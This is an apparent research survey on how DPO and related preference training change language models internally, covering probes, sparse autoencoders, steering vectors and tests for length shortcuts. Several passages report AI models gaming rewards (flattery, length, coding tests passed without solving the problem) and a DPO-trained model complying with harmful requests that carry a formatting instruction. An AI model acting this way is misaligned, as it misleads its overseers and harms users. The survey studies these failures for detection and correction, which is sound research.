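*MetaSteer* describes the step from this formula to DPO as a local approximation. The formula compares two next tokens after the same text, but two answers share the same text only until their first differing token. DPO also changes the model's weights rather than its activations directly, and a weight change affects each prompt differently.

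If DPO only added a constant vector d to a model's final activations, the model could learn habits of wording and length but could not directly learn to prefer correct answers. The vector would change each token's score by e · d, where e is the token's output embedding, regardless of the question (leaving aside a rescaling step in most models). It could make swear words less likely, headings more likely, or the end-of-answer marker less likely, but it could not make "56" more likely when the question is 7 × 8 and less likely when it is 7 × 9.

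A vector added at an earlier layer isn't limited to giving certain tokens fixed bonuses, because later layers combine it with what the model has computed from the prompt. It might make the model more likely to check its work. Olmo 3's 12-point gain on competition math after DPO is hard to explain by fixed bonuses, although longer worked solutions may account for part of it.

Toxicity is a favorable test for the steering account, since a model can become much less toxic by avoiding certain words. Datasets that mix math, advice and coding might produce much less uniform shifts. Even when a shift has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with a common direction, 19 percent of its squared length is orthogonal to that direction, and that part may depend on the question.

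In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed the output of one network component at a time and measured whether the preferred behavior became more or less likely. In the same model and on the same input, some components supported that behavior and others opposed it. DPO rearranged these effects considerably. It could weaken the opposing components, but some of their influence could remain, much as the toxic neurons remained in GPT-2.

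### Probes before and after DPO

The toxicity studies trained models on pairs made for one purpose. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) instead used the general-purpose UltraFeedback pairs to compare six training methods on three models with three to four billion parameters each. For each pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the chosen answer, then trained a probe on these differences to identify the chosen answer.

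The table gives the probe's accuracy at the best layer. KTO trains a model on single answers marked good or bad instead of on pairs.

| Model | Before training | DPO | SimPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 76.6% | 76.7% | 76.6% | 92.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.4% | 80.3% | 84.6% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.0% | 84.7% | 89.1% | 97.0% |

DPO made the chosen answer harder to identify in Llama and Qwen and had no effect in SmolLM3. To explain the drop, Sinha and colleagues trained a version of a sparse autoencoder that describes two models with one shared set of features. Most features survived DPO, but many changed direction. They conclude that DPO distorted a representation of preference that the models already had. The evidence is thin because about 95 percent of the features in the DPO comparisons had stopped activating by the end of the autoencoder's training.

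The DPO loss trains token probabilities and doesn't require any layer to keep a simple summary of which answer was better, so the table isn't evidence that DPO makes a model worse at recognizing good answers. MT-Bench scores rose only slightly, from 6.33 to 6.45 for Llama and from 7.35 to 7.39 for Qwen.

The probe may also be detecting something other than quality, since it could use any feature that differs between chosen and rejected answers. Sinha and colleagues report no control for length. They give two different locations for the activations, the last token of each answer and the last token of the prompt. The second can't be right for ordinary pairs, because the two answers share a prompt and the activations there would be identical. Activations at the end of an answer may well carry some information about its length, so a drop in accuracy could mean that length, quality or both had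 become harder to detect. Sinha and colleagues say they did not intervene on the network to find out which parts cause the behavior.

### The first tokens and the last one

Yang and colleagues cite a finding by Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, that aligned models differ from their unaligned versions mainly in the first few tokens of an answer. That makes sense for safety, because the opening words of a refusal largely determine the rest. If the finding also holds for models trained with DPO on general preferences, it is unclear how DPO changes the length of answers, since length depends on when the model produces a stop token at the end.

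An answer's length is partly determined early. An answer that opens by promising ten tips will probably be long, and a model can become wordier just by producing such openings more often.

But a large change in stopping could also fail to show up in a comparison by token position. Suppose DPO raises the probability of a particular opening word from 50 to 90 percent. The KL divergence between the two models at that token is 0.37. In the earlier example, DPO lowers the chance of stopping at each token from 1 to 0.5 percent, which doubles the average length of an answer. The divergence at each token is only about 0.0015, so a plot by position would show a spike at the start and almost nothing afterward. Over a 200-token answer, however, these small differences add up to 0.31, nearly as much as the divergence at the opening word.

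Real models stop mostly at natural endings, such as the end of a paragraph. The two models might assign very different probabilities to the end-of-answer marker at those places and agree everywhere else. Because paragraphs end at different positions in different answers, averaging by position would blur these differences too. Comparing the marker's probability in the two models at the ends of paragraphs would be more informative.

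An experiment could test how much of an answer's length is decided at the start by having the DPO model write the first 20 tokens and the reference model the rest, then swapping their roles. If answers are long whenever the DPO model writes the opening, the opening sets the length, but if they are long whenever it writes the rest, the change lies in what it does later, including when it stops.

### A small change is not the same as a shortcut

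People who call preference training "shallow" often conflate three claims: that the change inside the model is small or lies along few directions, that it is easy to undo, and that the model has learned a shortcut. The evidence above supports the first two, at least for toxicity, but has very little bearing on the third.

In the simplified model of weighted features, training moved the weights of hypothetical model A from earlier by 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on length, and those of model B by 0.1 and 0.9. The two changes are equally large, and each lies along a single direction, so subtracting one vector undoes it. They differ only in direction, and B's preference is a shortcut because its change is mostly on length.

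The toxicity experiments show that a change along one direction can carry the intended feature. Subtracting the probe's direction gave GPT-2 medium 85 percent of the improvement that Lee and colleagues got from DPO. The training pairs came from Wikipedia sentences and the test used very different prompts, so the lower toxicity was not tied to the training prompts.

A small change to a model can also capture more demanding preferences. Zhang and colleagues froze a model's weights and trained between 256 and 16,384 parameters in total to adjust its activations at a few places. The results on three tasks were competitive with DPO models, although the data and computing power were not matched. One task was to answer from a supplied document that contradicts what the model remembers, which requires using the prompt and not just favoring certain words. They also cite a method that computes steering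 vectors directly from preference pairs and reports results as good as DPO's or better on math and code. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) write in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* that the practical generality of such vectors is poorly understood.

A single direction can also produce behavior nobody wanted. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) studied a model that had learned during DPO to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a distractor. The paper computed a vector from the difference between activations on the DPO model's answers and on the SFT model's answers. Adding this vector to the SFT model raised its rate of harmful answers on such prompts from near zero to 29 percent. A constant vector could lengthen answers in the same way. If it lowers the score of the end-of-answer marker by 0.69, it halves the chance of stopping when that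 chance is small, as in the example above.

A change from DPO can also be the intended one even if it affects only part of what a model does. *The Value Axis* (2026) used DPO to train 50 models, each to pick a particular word from a set of options. On average, the rate of picking the right word rose from 27 to 88 percent. The paper also examined a direction in the models' activations that, according to the paper, tracks whether the model is on the right track. After DPO, the preferred word ranked higher on this direction when it appeared in the model's answer, but not when it appeared in the user's prompt. Since the training was meant only to teach each model to pick its word, it is hard to call this result a shortcut.

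A change that is easy to undo can be a security risk, because anyone with the weights could reverse it. In the model that Lee and colleagues trained, changing seven neurons was enough to restore toxicity. Yang and colleagues think small disruptions anywhere in a network might do the same, because DPO suppresses the old behavior so weakly. When a preference is unwanted, this weakness is useful, since a developer might remove the preference without further training. But a well-chosen preference can also be fragile, and a length bias could be hard to remove if training had spread it through many layers.

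Even for toxicity, the size and direction of the shift don't show exactly what the model learned. The probe's direction lies close to the vectors of swear words. In one sample from Lee and colleagues, GPT-2 medium continued the prompt "Holy" with a swear word and a cheerful remark about a book. After DPO, it continued with "cow" and another cheerful remark. Neither output was hostile to anyone. Avoiding swear words is the intended feature if the designers wanted a model that doesn't swear, but it is partly a shortcut if they wanted one that doesn't abuse people. Testing for that shortcut would take prompts that invite polite insults.

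## Reading length and quality from activations

The toxicity studies used a probe to find a direction for toxic text, and researchers can look for length the same way. A model's activations may encode how much it has written so far, how long the whole answer is likely to be, and how strongly extra length raises the implicit reward. Only the last is a length bias. A model may track the first two just to finish its answers properly, so finding them is weak evidence that DPO taught a length shortcut.

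### What a length probe outputs

To train a length probe, a researcher runs the model on a few thousand texts, saves the activations h at one layer and one token position, and fits a regression:

predicted length = w · h + c

Here w is the probe's direction and c is a constant. Some researchers use a small neural network instead of this linear formula. Either way, the probe predicts a length for each text, and researchers measure its accuracy on texts left out of training.

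To see what DPO changed, the researcher should train the probe on the reference model and apply it unchanged to the DPO model. Suppose the reference model's answers average 250 tokens and the DPO model's average 330. A new probe fitted to the DPO model would predict about 330 on average even if the two models' activations were the same. On the same prompts, the original probe would predict more than 250 on average only if the activations had moved along the probe's direction.

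A length preference can also grow without any change in the feature that tracks length. Suppose a feature for the running count has an activation of 2, and later layers ignore it. If DPO gives this feature a weight of −0.1 in the score of the end-of-answer marker, the marker's score falls by 0.2 and answers get longer. The feature's activation is still 2, so a probe that reads it would show no change.

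### The expected length of an answer

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, tested whether the length of a model's answer can be predicted from its activations before it writes any of the answer. They used four chat models and the four base models they came from, all with seven to eight billion parameters. They had each model answer prompts and counted the tokens in each answer. They then trained small networks to predict the token count from the activations on the prompt alone.

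The predictions followed the true lengths closely for the chat models, while the correlation for the base models was weaker but still positive. The predictions also correlated well with true length when the training and test prompts came from different datasets. A network with about 16 hidden units was enough, and accuracy peaked in the middle layers. Within a family of models, larger ones had more predictable response lengths.

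Dong and colleagues interpret this as planning, but a probe could also predict length by recognizing the type of request. Many prompts indicate roughly how long the answer will be, as a request for an essay leads to more text than a question about a capital city. Comparing the probe with a classifier given only the prompt's text would show how much the activations add. For DPO, a better test would use prompts on which the trained and reference models write answers of very different lengths, and check whether each model's activations predict the length of its own answers better than the length of the other model's.

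*LARFT* (2026), a paper on getting models to follow length instructions, trained probes to read answer length from activations. At the first generated token, the probes could predict the final length from around layer 10. At the last token, they could read the accumulated length from layer 2, which isn't surprising because a transformer receives information about each token's position. The signal at the first token may partly reflect a length that the prompt asked for.

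These results suggest where to look for DPO's effect on length. If DPO lengthens answers by changing how they open, a probe on the prompt or the first token should predict longer answers than it did before DPO. If DPO mainly makes the model less likely to stop, that prediction could stay the same even as the answers get longer.

### Sparse autoencoders

A researcher can train a probe only for a property that someone has labeled. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns to rewrite a list of activations x as a longer list f, in which most entries are zero, and then to reconstruct x from f:

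f = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α · (sum of the entries of f)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and W_enc, W_dec, b_enc and b_dec are learned. The penalty α pushes most entries of f to zero, so the reconstruction x̂ is a constant plus a weighted sum of a few directions, one for each active feature. Each token therefore gets a short list of active features and their strengths. To name a feature, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and have a person or a language model describe what those texts have in common.

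A sparse autoencoder may not represent length well, because its penalty favors features that are off most of the time, while every token has a position in its text. The autoencoder might spread length over several features, such as one for the later items of a long list and another for closing summaries. A researcher would have to notice that these features all relate to length and check whether they became active more often, or more strongly, after DPO.

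Sparse autoencoders give more direct results for separate reward models. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of sparse features, so a reader could see a positive weight on a feature for padding. A model trained with DPO has no such list of weights, because its implicit reward comes from the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer.

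Feature names also need checking. GPT-4o described one feature in that reward model, which had a positive weight, as technical or analytical contexts, such as scientific calculations and programming. Two of the feature's three sample texts end by stating a final answer in a box, and the third is the closing sentence of an answer about code. The feature might track mathematics, but it might also track answers that end neatly.

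### Comparing two models on the same text

Model diffing compares a model's internals before and after training. In the simplest version, a researcher runs the reference model and the DPO model on the same text and subtracts the reference model's activations from the DPO model's at every token. Suppose the difference along a length probe's direction is 0.4 at token 100 and 1.2 at token 300. The DPO model then encodes the running token count more strongly. If the difference were 0.4 at both positions, the activations would have shifted by a constant amount, which could have nothing to do with length.

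Both models have to process the same answers, because if each processed only its own, the DPO model's longer answers would activate length features more even if nothing inside the model had changed. Using only the training pairs could hide a length effect, as it would have for Park and colleagues, so a thorough comparison would run both models on both sets of answers.

Sparse features make the differences easier to interpret, but an autoencoder trained on the reference model may not describe the DPO model well and would miss anything new that DPO created. Training one autoencoder on both models, as Sinha and colleagues did, avoids these problems in principle, though few of their features stayed active.

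### Style features in preference training

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, avoided the problem of changing features by freezing the model. They used the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion parameters, which already had sparse autoencoders. At a single layer, they added a small network, the adapter, which takes the activations and outputs an adjustment for each sparse feature, most of them zero. The autoencoder's decoder turns these adjustments into a vector that is added to the residual stream. They trained only the adapter, using SimPO on UltraFeedback, so everything it learned is expressed as increases or decreases in features.

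A language model then sorted the features by their written descriptions. Style features covered elements such as markdown, lists and punctuation, and alignment features covered ethics, safety and honesty. The share of active features that were about style rose by 155 percent in the smaller model and 256 percent in the larger one, while the alignment share fell by 44 and 54 percent.

Ferrao and colleagues also set the adapter's adjustments to zero for one category at a time and measured the training loss, which is lower when the adapter fits the preference data better.

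| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Style share of active features, before → after | 19% → 50% | 12% → 42% |
| Alignment share, before → after | 23% → 13% | 19% → 9% |
| Loss without the adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Loss with the full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Loss with style adjustments off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Loss with alignment adjustments off | 2.63 | 2.67 |

The alignment features' share fell partly because style features took up more of the total, leaving less for everything else. If all the other features had lost share in proportion, the alignment share would have fallen by 37 percent in the smaller model and 34 percent in the larger one. The actual falls were larger, but not by as much as the headline figures suggest. The study doesn't compare style with content in general, because features for mathematics or factual knowledge belong to neither the style nor the alignment category.

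The loss figures are better evidence that the adapter relied on style. Turning off the style adjustments undid 58 percent of the improvement in loss for the smaller model and 21 percent for the larger one. Per feature, style mattered about 37 times as much as alignment in the smaller model and nearly 6 times as much in the larger. But when Ferrao and colleagues trained a new adapter for the larger model without style features, it reached a loss of 2.62, close to the original 2.46, so style was the easier way to lower that model's loss but not the only way.

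The trained models also wrote very bad answers. The larger model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 34.7 to 0.2 percent, and its score on grade-school math fell from 75.7 to zero. Training without style features raised the win rate only to 5.6 percent. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the adapter pushed style features to extremes because SimPO, unlike DPO, doesn't penalize drift from the original model. A DPO model may therefore use the same features more moderately.

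Style features grew in both models, but the average answer became 30 percent shorter in the smaller model and 16 percent longer in the larger one. The experiment therefore supports the claim that preference training can favor formatting over honesty, but it provides little evidence about length.

### Sparse features of the preference data

A similar analysis can show what a dataset could teach a model before anyone trains on it. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders to describe the two answers in each pair, then identified the features that predict which answer people preferred. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, applied the autoencoders to text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarize a text's content. It found that five to ten concepts, such as an answer having several paragraphs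 with headers, accounted for much of the preference signal in six datasets.

Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences that a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. In the log-linear model described earlier, the first roughly corresponds to how much a feature varies within pairs, and the second to how far its average differs between chosen and rejected answers. If the two answers in every pair had the same length, the dataset could not be used to measure a length preference or to teach one directly.

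Preferences differ between datasets. Movva and colleagues report that Reddit users favored informal answers and jokes, while annotators in two other datasets disliked them. Users of LMArena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, tended to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic content. Relabeling the harmful examples improved safety by 37 percent with no loss in general performance.

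Like Curci and colleagues' style classifier, these features describe the preference pairs, so they show which shortcuts are available to a model but not which ones it learned. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* examines the trained model. It uses probes on sparse features to estimate the feedback signal that a fine-tuned model has learned, then compares the estimate with the true feedback. For length, a researcher could compare the two on ties, where the true feedback should not favor the longer answer.

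### Length and sycophancy in a reward model

Habits rewarded during training may also be related inside a network. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on the activations of separate reward models. Each detector learned to distinguish good answers from answers that earned a high reward by exploiting one weakness: a preference for flattery, a preference for length, or coding tests that a program can pass without solving the problem.

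Detectors had an AUROC of 0.82 for sycophancy, 0.79 for length and 0.84 for coding exploits when each was tested on the weakness it was trained on. The sycophancy and length detectors also worked on each other's weakness, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from the coding exploits was much weaker, at 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. Using the sycophancy detector to reduce the reward for suspicious answers during reinforcement learning shortened the average answer from 347 to 178 tokens. Using the length detector instead lowered the sycophancy rate from 72.4 to 42.1 percent.

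The transfer suggests that length and sycophancy exploits look alike in the reward model's activations, although it doesn't measure how much they overlap. The detector could also have transferred by recognizing where an answer came from, since the good answers came from the preference dataset and the exploitative ones from a model trained to raise the reward. This would work fairly well on both length and sycophancy even if the exploits had nothing else in common.

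Beigi and colleagues did check for another simple cue. In the reward model's activations, the difference between a prompt's chosen and rejected answers defines a preference direction. A detector that used only an answer's position along it had an average AUROC of 0.64. They then built a test set that reversed the usual relationship, with good answers scoring low on this direction and exploits scoring high. The simple detector's AUROC fell to 0.43, worse than chance, while the full detector's fell only from 0.82 to 0.79. The same design would work for a probe said to read quality, with conflict pairs as the test set.

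### "Good reasoning" features that tracked finished solutions

*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* shows how easily such an analysis can go wrong. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) wanted to find sparse features for good reasoning. They collected solutions with numerical rewards from reinforcement learning runs, and kept 1,000 with a high reward and 1,000 with a low one. They removed very short, repetitive or incoherent texts. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B for these solutions.

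The method's promising first result was weak evidence that it worked, because the team chose features that separated 2,000 examples and then measured the separation on the same examples. This produces a high score almost automatically. The team measured how well features separated the two groups with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when groups form distinct clusters and near 0 when they overlap. All the features together scored 0.005. When the team kept and plotted only the features that individually distinguished good solutions from bad, the score was 0.79.

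They therefore checked whether anything simpler could separate the groups. The AUROC figures below are for simple classifiers that saw only the listed information.

| Information given to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Words and short phrases in the solution | 0.84 |
| The same, without digits or answer-formatting cues | 0.83 |
| Length, whether the reasoning section was closed, whether there was a boxed answer | 0.70 |
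| Length alone | 0.60 |

The word-based classifier still reached 0.75 on held-out solutions. Boxed answers appeared in 99 percent of good solutions and 69 percent of bad ones, and every good solution closed its reasoning section, compared with 83 percent of bad ones. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly tracked whether a solution was complete.

They also tried an existing autoencoder for the same layer of the same model, trained on ordinary text. It didn't separate the groups, and the silhouette score was 0.02 even for the 50 features that differed most between them. The separation therefore depended on training an autoencoder on these particular solutions. They did not train one on similar solutions without selecting by reward, which would have shown whether the reward mattered.

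The conclusion about completeness is plausible but slightly stronger than the evidence supports. The 0.70 has an uncertainty of about 0.20, and the classifier that used words did just as well after the team removed the formatting cues, so the groups also differed in vocabulary. Completeness is also part of quality, since a solution that never reaches an answer is worse. The error was calling the features "good reasoning". The data came from reinforcement learning, not DPO, and the results are from single runs, but the same error could occur with any labels that correlate with the form of an answer.

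Length alone was a surprisingly poor predictor of quality, given that the median good solution had 1,211 words and the median bad one 453. Some bad solutions may have been very long because they never finished. A simple classifier would miss this pattern because it can only model a chance of a good solution that keeps rising or falling with length. A straight-line correction for length may also miss it when used to check a probe.

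### Probes trained on confounded labels

A probe learns whatever predicts its labels. In Curci and colleagues' Qwen data, the chosen answer is longer in about 80 percent of pairs, so a probe that uses only length would pick the chosen answer about 80 percent of the time. Sinha and colleagues found accuracies in this range after DPO, but accuracy at this level doesn't show that a probe detects quality.

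Methods that select features by comparing chosen and rejected answers have the same weakness. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) selects the sparse features whose frequency of activation at the last token differs most between preferred and rejected answers, in each direction. It then trains a small network on these features to predict preferences. On truthfulness data, this was more accurate than conventional reward models while training less than 1 percent as many parameters. But the procedure doesn't match answers for length. If a feature for long answers is active in 60 percent of chosen answers and 40 percent of rejected ones, it will rank above a feature for accurate answers that is active in 55 and 45 percent.

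Liu and colleagues use their reward model to filter new pairs for rounds of DPO, discarding a pair when the answer marked better gets the lower score. If the reward model had learned to favor longer answers, the filter would tend to discard pairs where the shorter answer is marked better, and those pairs could counter the bias.

The obvious remedy is to train probes on pairs of equal length, but this discards most of the data. If length differences within pairs follow a normal distribution centered on zero with a standard deviation of 100 tokens, only about 8 percent of pairs differ by 10 tokens or less, so a dataset of 60,000 pairs shrinks to 4,800. A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 weights, so it could almost certainly label that many training pairs perfectly even if the labels were random, and it would need strict limits on its weights. Allowing differences of up to 50 tokens keeps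 about 23,000 pairs but reintroduces some of the length signal.

Another option, which discards less data, is to balance the pairs so that the better answer is longer in half and shorter in the other half. If the better answer is longer in 60 percent of the original pairs, this keeps 80 percent of the data. But as in the log-linear model, removing the average length gap can give length a negative weight, so the probe may score long answers too low. Pairs of equal length don't have this problem, because length can't help the probe tell the two answers apart.

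Matching also changes what "quality" means. Among answers of equal length, few will be better because they include a step that the other leaves out, so the probe may not learn to recognize completeness. Matching also leaves differences other than length, such as vocabulary. In Nagilla and colleagues' data, length alone separated the groups much less well than vocabulary did, so their features would probably still have looked like good reasoning if all the solutions had been equally long. A classifier trained only on the words of the same matched pairs is a useful baseline. If it does as well as the probe, the probe hasn't shown that the activations contain anything beyond the wording.

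### Information that a model has but doesn't use

Even a probe trained on perfectly matched data shows only that the activations contain some information, which the model may not use. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, a small network could predict the length of an answer from a model's activations, but the models did poorly when asked to estimate it themselves.

A reward model computes the reward as a weighted sum of its final activations. Every component of the network adds to these activations, so the reward splits exactly into one contribution per component. These contributions seem to show which components matter. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared them with the results of activation patching, in which the reward model processes the preferred answer with one component's activations replaced by those from the rejected answer.

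Nadaf compared the size of each component's contribution with the effect of replacing that component, using three pairs in each of two reward models with eight billion parameters. Across the 64 components, the average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. On one pair, the largest contributions came from the last three layers, but replacing parts of the first two layers changed the reward most.

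With so few pairs, the exact figures mean little, and some disagreement is expected. All later layers depend on the first one, so replacing its output disrupts the whole computation, whether or not that layer has anything to do with quality. Late components can matter less than their contributions suggest if other parts of the network supply the same information. But the comparison shows that a large contribution to the reward isn't the same as a large effect on it.

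Nadaf also estimated directions for six concepts, including verbosity, and compared each with the weights that produce the reward. In one of the models, the verbosity direction had a cosine similarity of 0.32 with these weights, and adding the direction to the activations raised the reward. Both results suggest a preference for wordy answers, but when the same model scored three pairs of texts that differed in length, it tended to give the longer one a lower reward.

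Three pairs are too few to settle which result is right, but the other directions suggest that the verbosity direction doesn't measure only verbosity. The directions for confidence and hedging both had positive similarities with the reward weights, 0.26 and 0.25, although the two traits are close to opposites. The six directions probably share some property of the texts used to find them, so removing one would not necessarily remove the preference it is named after. Lamparth and colleagues make the same point about estimating how much a reward relies on a feature and then subtracting that amount. They argue that this removes a correlation measured on one set of answers, not the feature's causal effect.

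## Interventions that test whether length drives the preference

A probe can find length in a model's activations whether or not the model's preferences depend on it. Testing for dependence means changing the activations that encode length and checking whether the implicit reward changes too. The steps below do this in a DPO-trained model, with the reference model for comparison. Each step uses an established technique, but no published study appears to have run the whole sequence on length after DPO.

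### Four steps

The researcher first needs a direction for length and another for quality. For length, the material is ties in which one answer is a longer version of the other. The researcher runs both answers through the DPO model, averages the activations at one layer over each answer's tokens, and takes the mean difference:

v_length = average of (h_long − h_short), scaled to length 1

For quality, the pairs contain a better and a worse answer with about the same number of tokens:

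v_quality = average of (h_better − h_worse), scaled to length 1

The second step removes one direction at a time from the DPO model while it processes conflict pairs, which should be new to the analysis. With v for the direction, the activations at each token become:

h′ = h − (h · v) v

Nothing is left along v, and the researcher recomputes the reward margins.

Removing any direction tends to damage a model slightly, so this step needs a control. If the damage makes every token slightly less probable, the longer answer loses more total log-probability, and the margin on a conflict pair moves toward the shorter answer as if the intervention had removed a length preference. Removing random directions that cause similar damage shows how large this effect is. Removing the tested direction from the reference model too helps isolate what DPO added.

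In the third step, the researcher adds v_length to the reference model's activations and adjusts the strength until its answers are as long as the DPO model's. A judge then compares the steered answers with those of the usual baseline. If the reference model wins 10 percent of comparisons, the DPO model 20 percent and the steered model 14 percent, then steering for length reproduces 40 percent of DPO's gain in win rate.

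The last step is activation patching between the reference model and the DPO model. Both process the same answer, and the researcher replaces the activations of a few layers in the reference model with those from the same layers of the DPO model. Every token has a counterpart in the other model, which isn't true when patching between a long answer and a short one. The researcher measures the resulting margins separately on pairs of equally good answers that differ in length and on length-matched pairs that differ in quality.

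The table shows what three hypothetical models would do, using illustrative numbers. The quality learner gives a better answer 1 unit of implicit reward and ignores length. The length learner gives 1 unit per 100 extra tokens and ignores quality. The mixture gives 0.6 units for a better answer and 0.4 units per 100 extra tokens. All three have a margin of 1 on training pairs in which the better answer is 100 tokens longer. In the conflict pairs, the better answer is 100 tokens shorter.

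| Illustrative result | Length learner | Quality learner | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin on conflict pairs, no intervention | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Same, length direction removed | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Same, quality direction removed | −1.0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Share of DPO's win-rate gain returned by steering for length | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| Patched reference model, margin on ties 100 tokens apart | 0.8 | 0 | 0.32 |
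| Patched reference model, margin on length-matched pairs | 0 | 0.8 | 0.48 |

For the patching rows, we assume the chosen layers account for 80 percent of what DPO changed. For the removal rows, we assume the two directions are at right angles and nothing else in the model encodes length or quality.

The first row separates the models without access to activations. Removing the length direction also tests whether length explains the preference. If a model's margin on conflict pairs stays at −1 after the removal, either the researcher found the wrong direction or the preference depends on something that correlates with length, such as headings.

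The steering row is the least certain because it assumes that length and quality contribute to the judge's win rates in the same proportions as they do to the implicit reward, which may not be true. If the judge ignored length, a model that had learned only length would show no gain for steering to recover. A model that had learned quality may also write longer answers because they contain more, so steering for length could recover some of its gain if the judge prefers long text. In the length-matched comparisons in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, between a sixth and a third of DPO's gain disappeared, which gives a rough expectation for real models. If steering recovered much more than a third of the gain for those models, that would suggest that the length direction encodes something besides length.

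### Published results for the separate steps

The toxicity experiments described earlier come closest to the full sequence on a DPO model, since they involved finding a direction, subtracting it and patching neurons from one model into the other. For length, the closest work on removal used separate reward models. Fein and colleagues trained linear probes for several biases and projected the probes' directions out of the activations. This reduced biases related to length, uncertainty and the position of an answer, with no significant loss of accuracy on a general benchmark for reward models. Probes trained on synthetic examples also worked on other data. The method did not work well for sycophancy or for sensitivity to the style of particular models.

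A reward model's length preference seems to lie largely along one direction in its activations, but a DPO model's may not. The reward model computes its score from the activations at the end of an answer, while the DPO model's implicit reward sums a log-ratio over every token. A preference for length could therefore enter the DPO model's reward at the opening, at each paragraph break, or through small changes throughout the answer.

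*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) intervenes on individual neurons. In two reward models, the neurons most strongly correlated with each of five biases were mostly in the early layers. For length, most were in the query projections, which help determine which earlier tokens the network draws on at each point. Among the variants compared, correcting all five biases together gave the highest ordinary win rate on AlpacaEval after alignment training and the second-highest length-controlled win rate.

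Activation steering can change output length. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) computes a verbosity vector from prompts with instructions such as "Provide a long answer". On 50 prompts, outputs got longer as the vector's weight rose. A vector made from instructions may partly encode obedience to a request, so one made from ties would be better for testing DPO. For models that reason at length before answering, *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) argues that the directions controlling the amount of reasoning are already set once the model has processed the question, so steering at the end of the prompt might be enough.

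A failed steering test is weak evidence against a length shortcut. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares vectors extracted from activations with vectors trained by gradient descent to produce the behavior. Over nine behaviors, the trained vectors averaged 0.68 and the extracted ones 0.17, even with the best of six extracted variants picked after seeing their scores. For writing in French or in the voice of a pirate, the extracted vectors did no better than the unmodified model. They nearly matched the trained ones only on bullet points (0.88 against 0.89), which is mildly encouraging because length is also a matter of format. If an extracted length vector doesn't lengthen answers, the researcher can train one, though training may find a vector that changes more than length.

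The closest patching study is Chaudhury (2025). *Alignment is Localized* compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, a 16-layer model, on 80 pairs from a human preference dataset. Chaudhury replaced one layer's activations in the base model with the tuned model's and measured how much more probable the preferred answer became relative to the other. Patching the middle layers had the largest effect, and four components of the patched activations reproduced nearly all of it.

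This patching experiment is weak evidence about DPO. The tuned and base models differ by all of the post-training, which Chaudhury describes as supervised fine-tuning, although a figure labels the comparison as DPO. The claim that one layer dominates relies partly on a regression in which only layer 8 has a nonzero coefficient. That coefficient is negative, so a larger change at layer 8 went with a smaller effect. If the experiment replaced the full residual stream, patching after the last layer should have reproduced the tuned model's output almost exactly, so the small effect reported for late layers is hard to interpret. The measure also sums log-probabilities over tokens without controlling for length, so a patch that made all text slightly more probable would favor the longer answer.

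Studies differ on which layers to examine. The bias neurons were mostly in early layers, and Chaudhury's effect was in the middle layers. Nadaf projected each layer's activations onto the weights that produce the reward, using about 695 pairs per reward model. On the verbosity pairs, the score gap between the two answers reached half its final size 93 percent of the way through one model and 68 percent of the way through the other. These methods measure different things (correlation, the effect of a replacement, and the build-up of a score), and none of the three studies tested a model both before and after DPO. A researcher testing for a length shortcut should therefore patch every layer rather than start from any of these locations.

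### Tracing a behavior back to training pairs

Interventions on activations show what a behavior depends on inside a model. Researchers can also use an activation direction to find the training pairs that caused the behavior, remove them and retrain. Xiao and Aranguri did this in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (February 2026) with OLMo 2 7B, whose DPO data had 378,341 pairs. For each prompt, OLMo's developers had sampled answers from a pool of 20 models and graded them with GPT-4o. They used the best answer as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the others.

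After DPO, the model sometimes complied with harmful requests that ended in a harmless formatting instruction. One test prompt asked for something harmful to yell at one's parents in 50 words or fewer. The SFT model refused with or without the word limit. The DPO model refused the plain request but gave harmful answers to about 7.6 percent of requests with an added instruction, measured on 120 prompts with 100 answers each.

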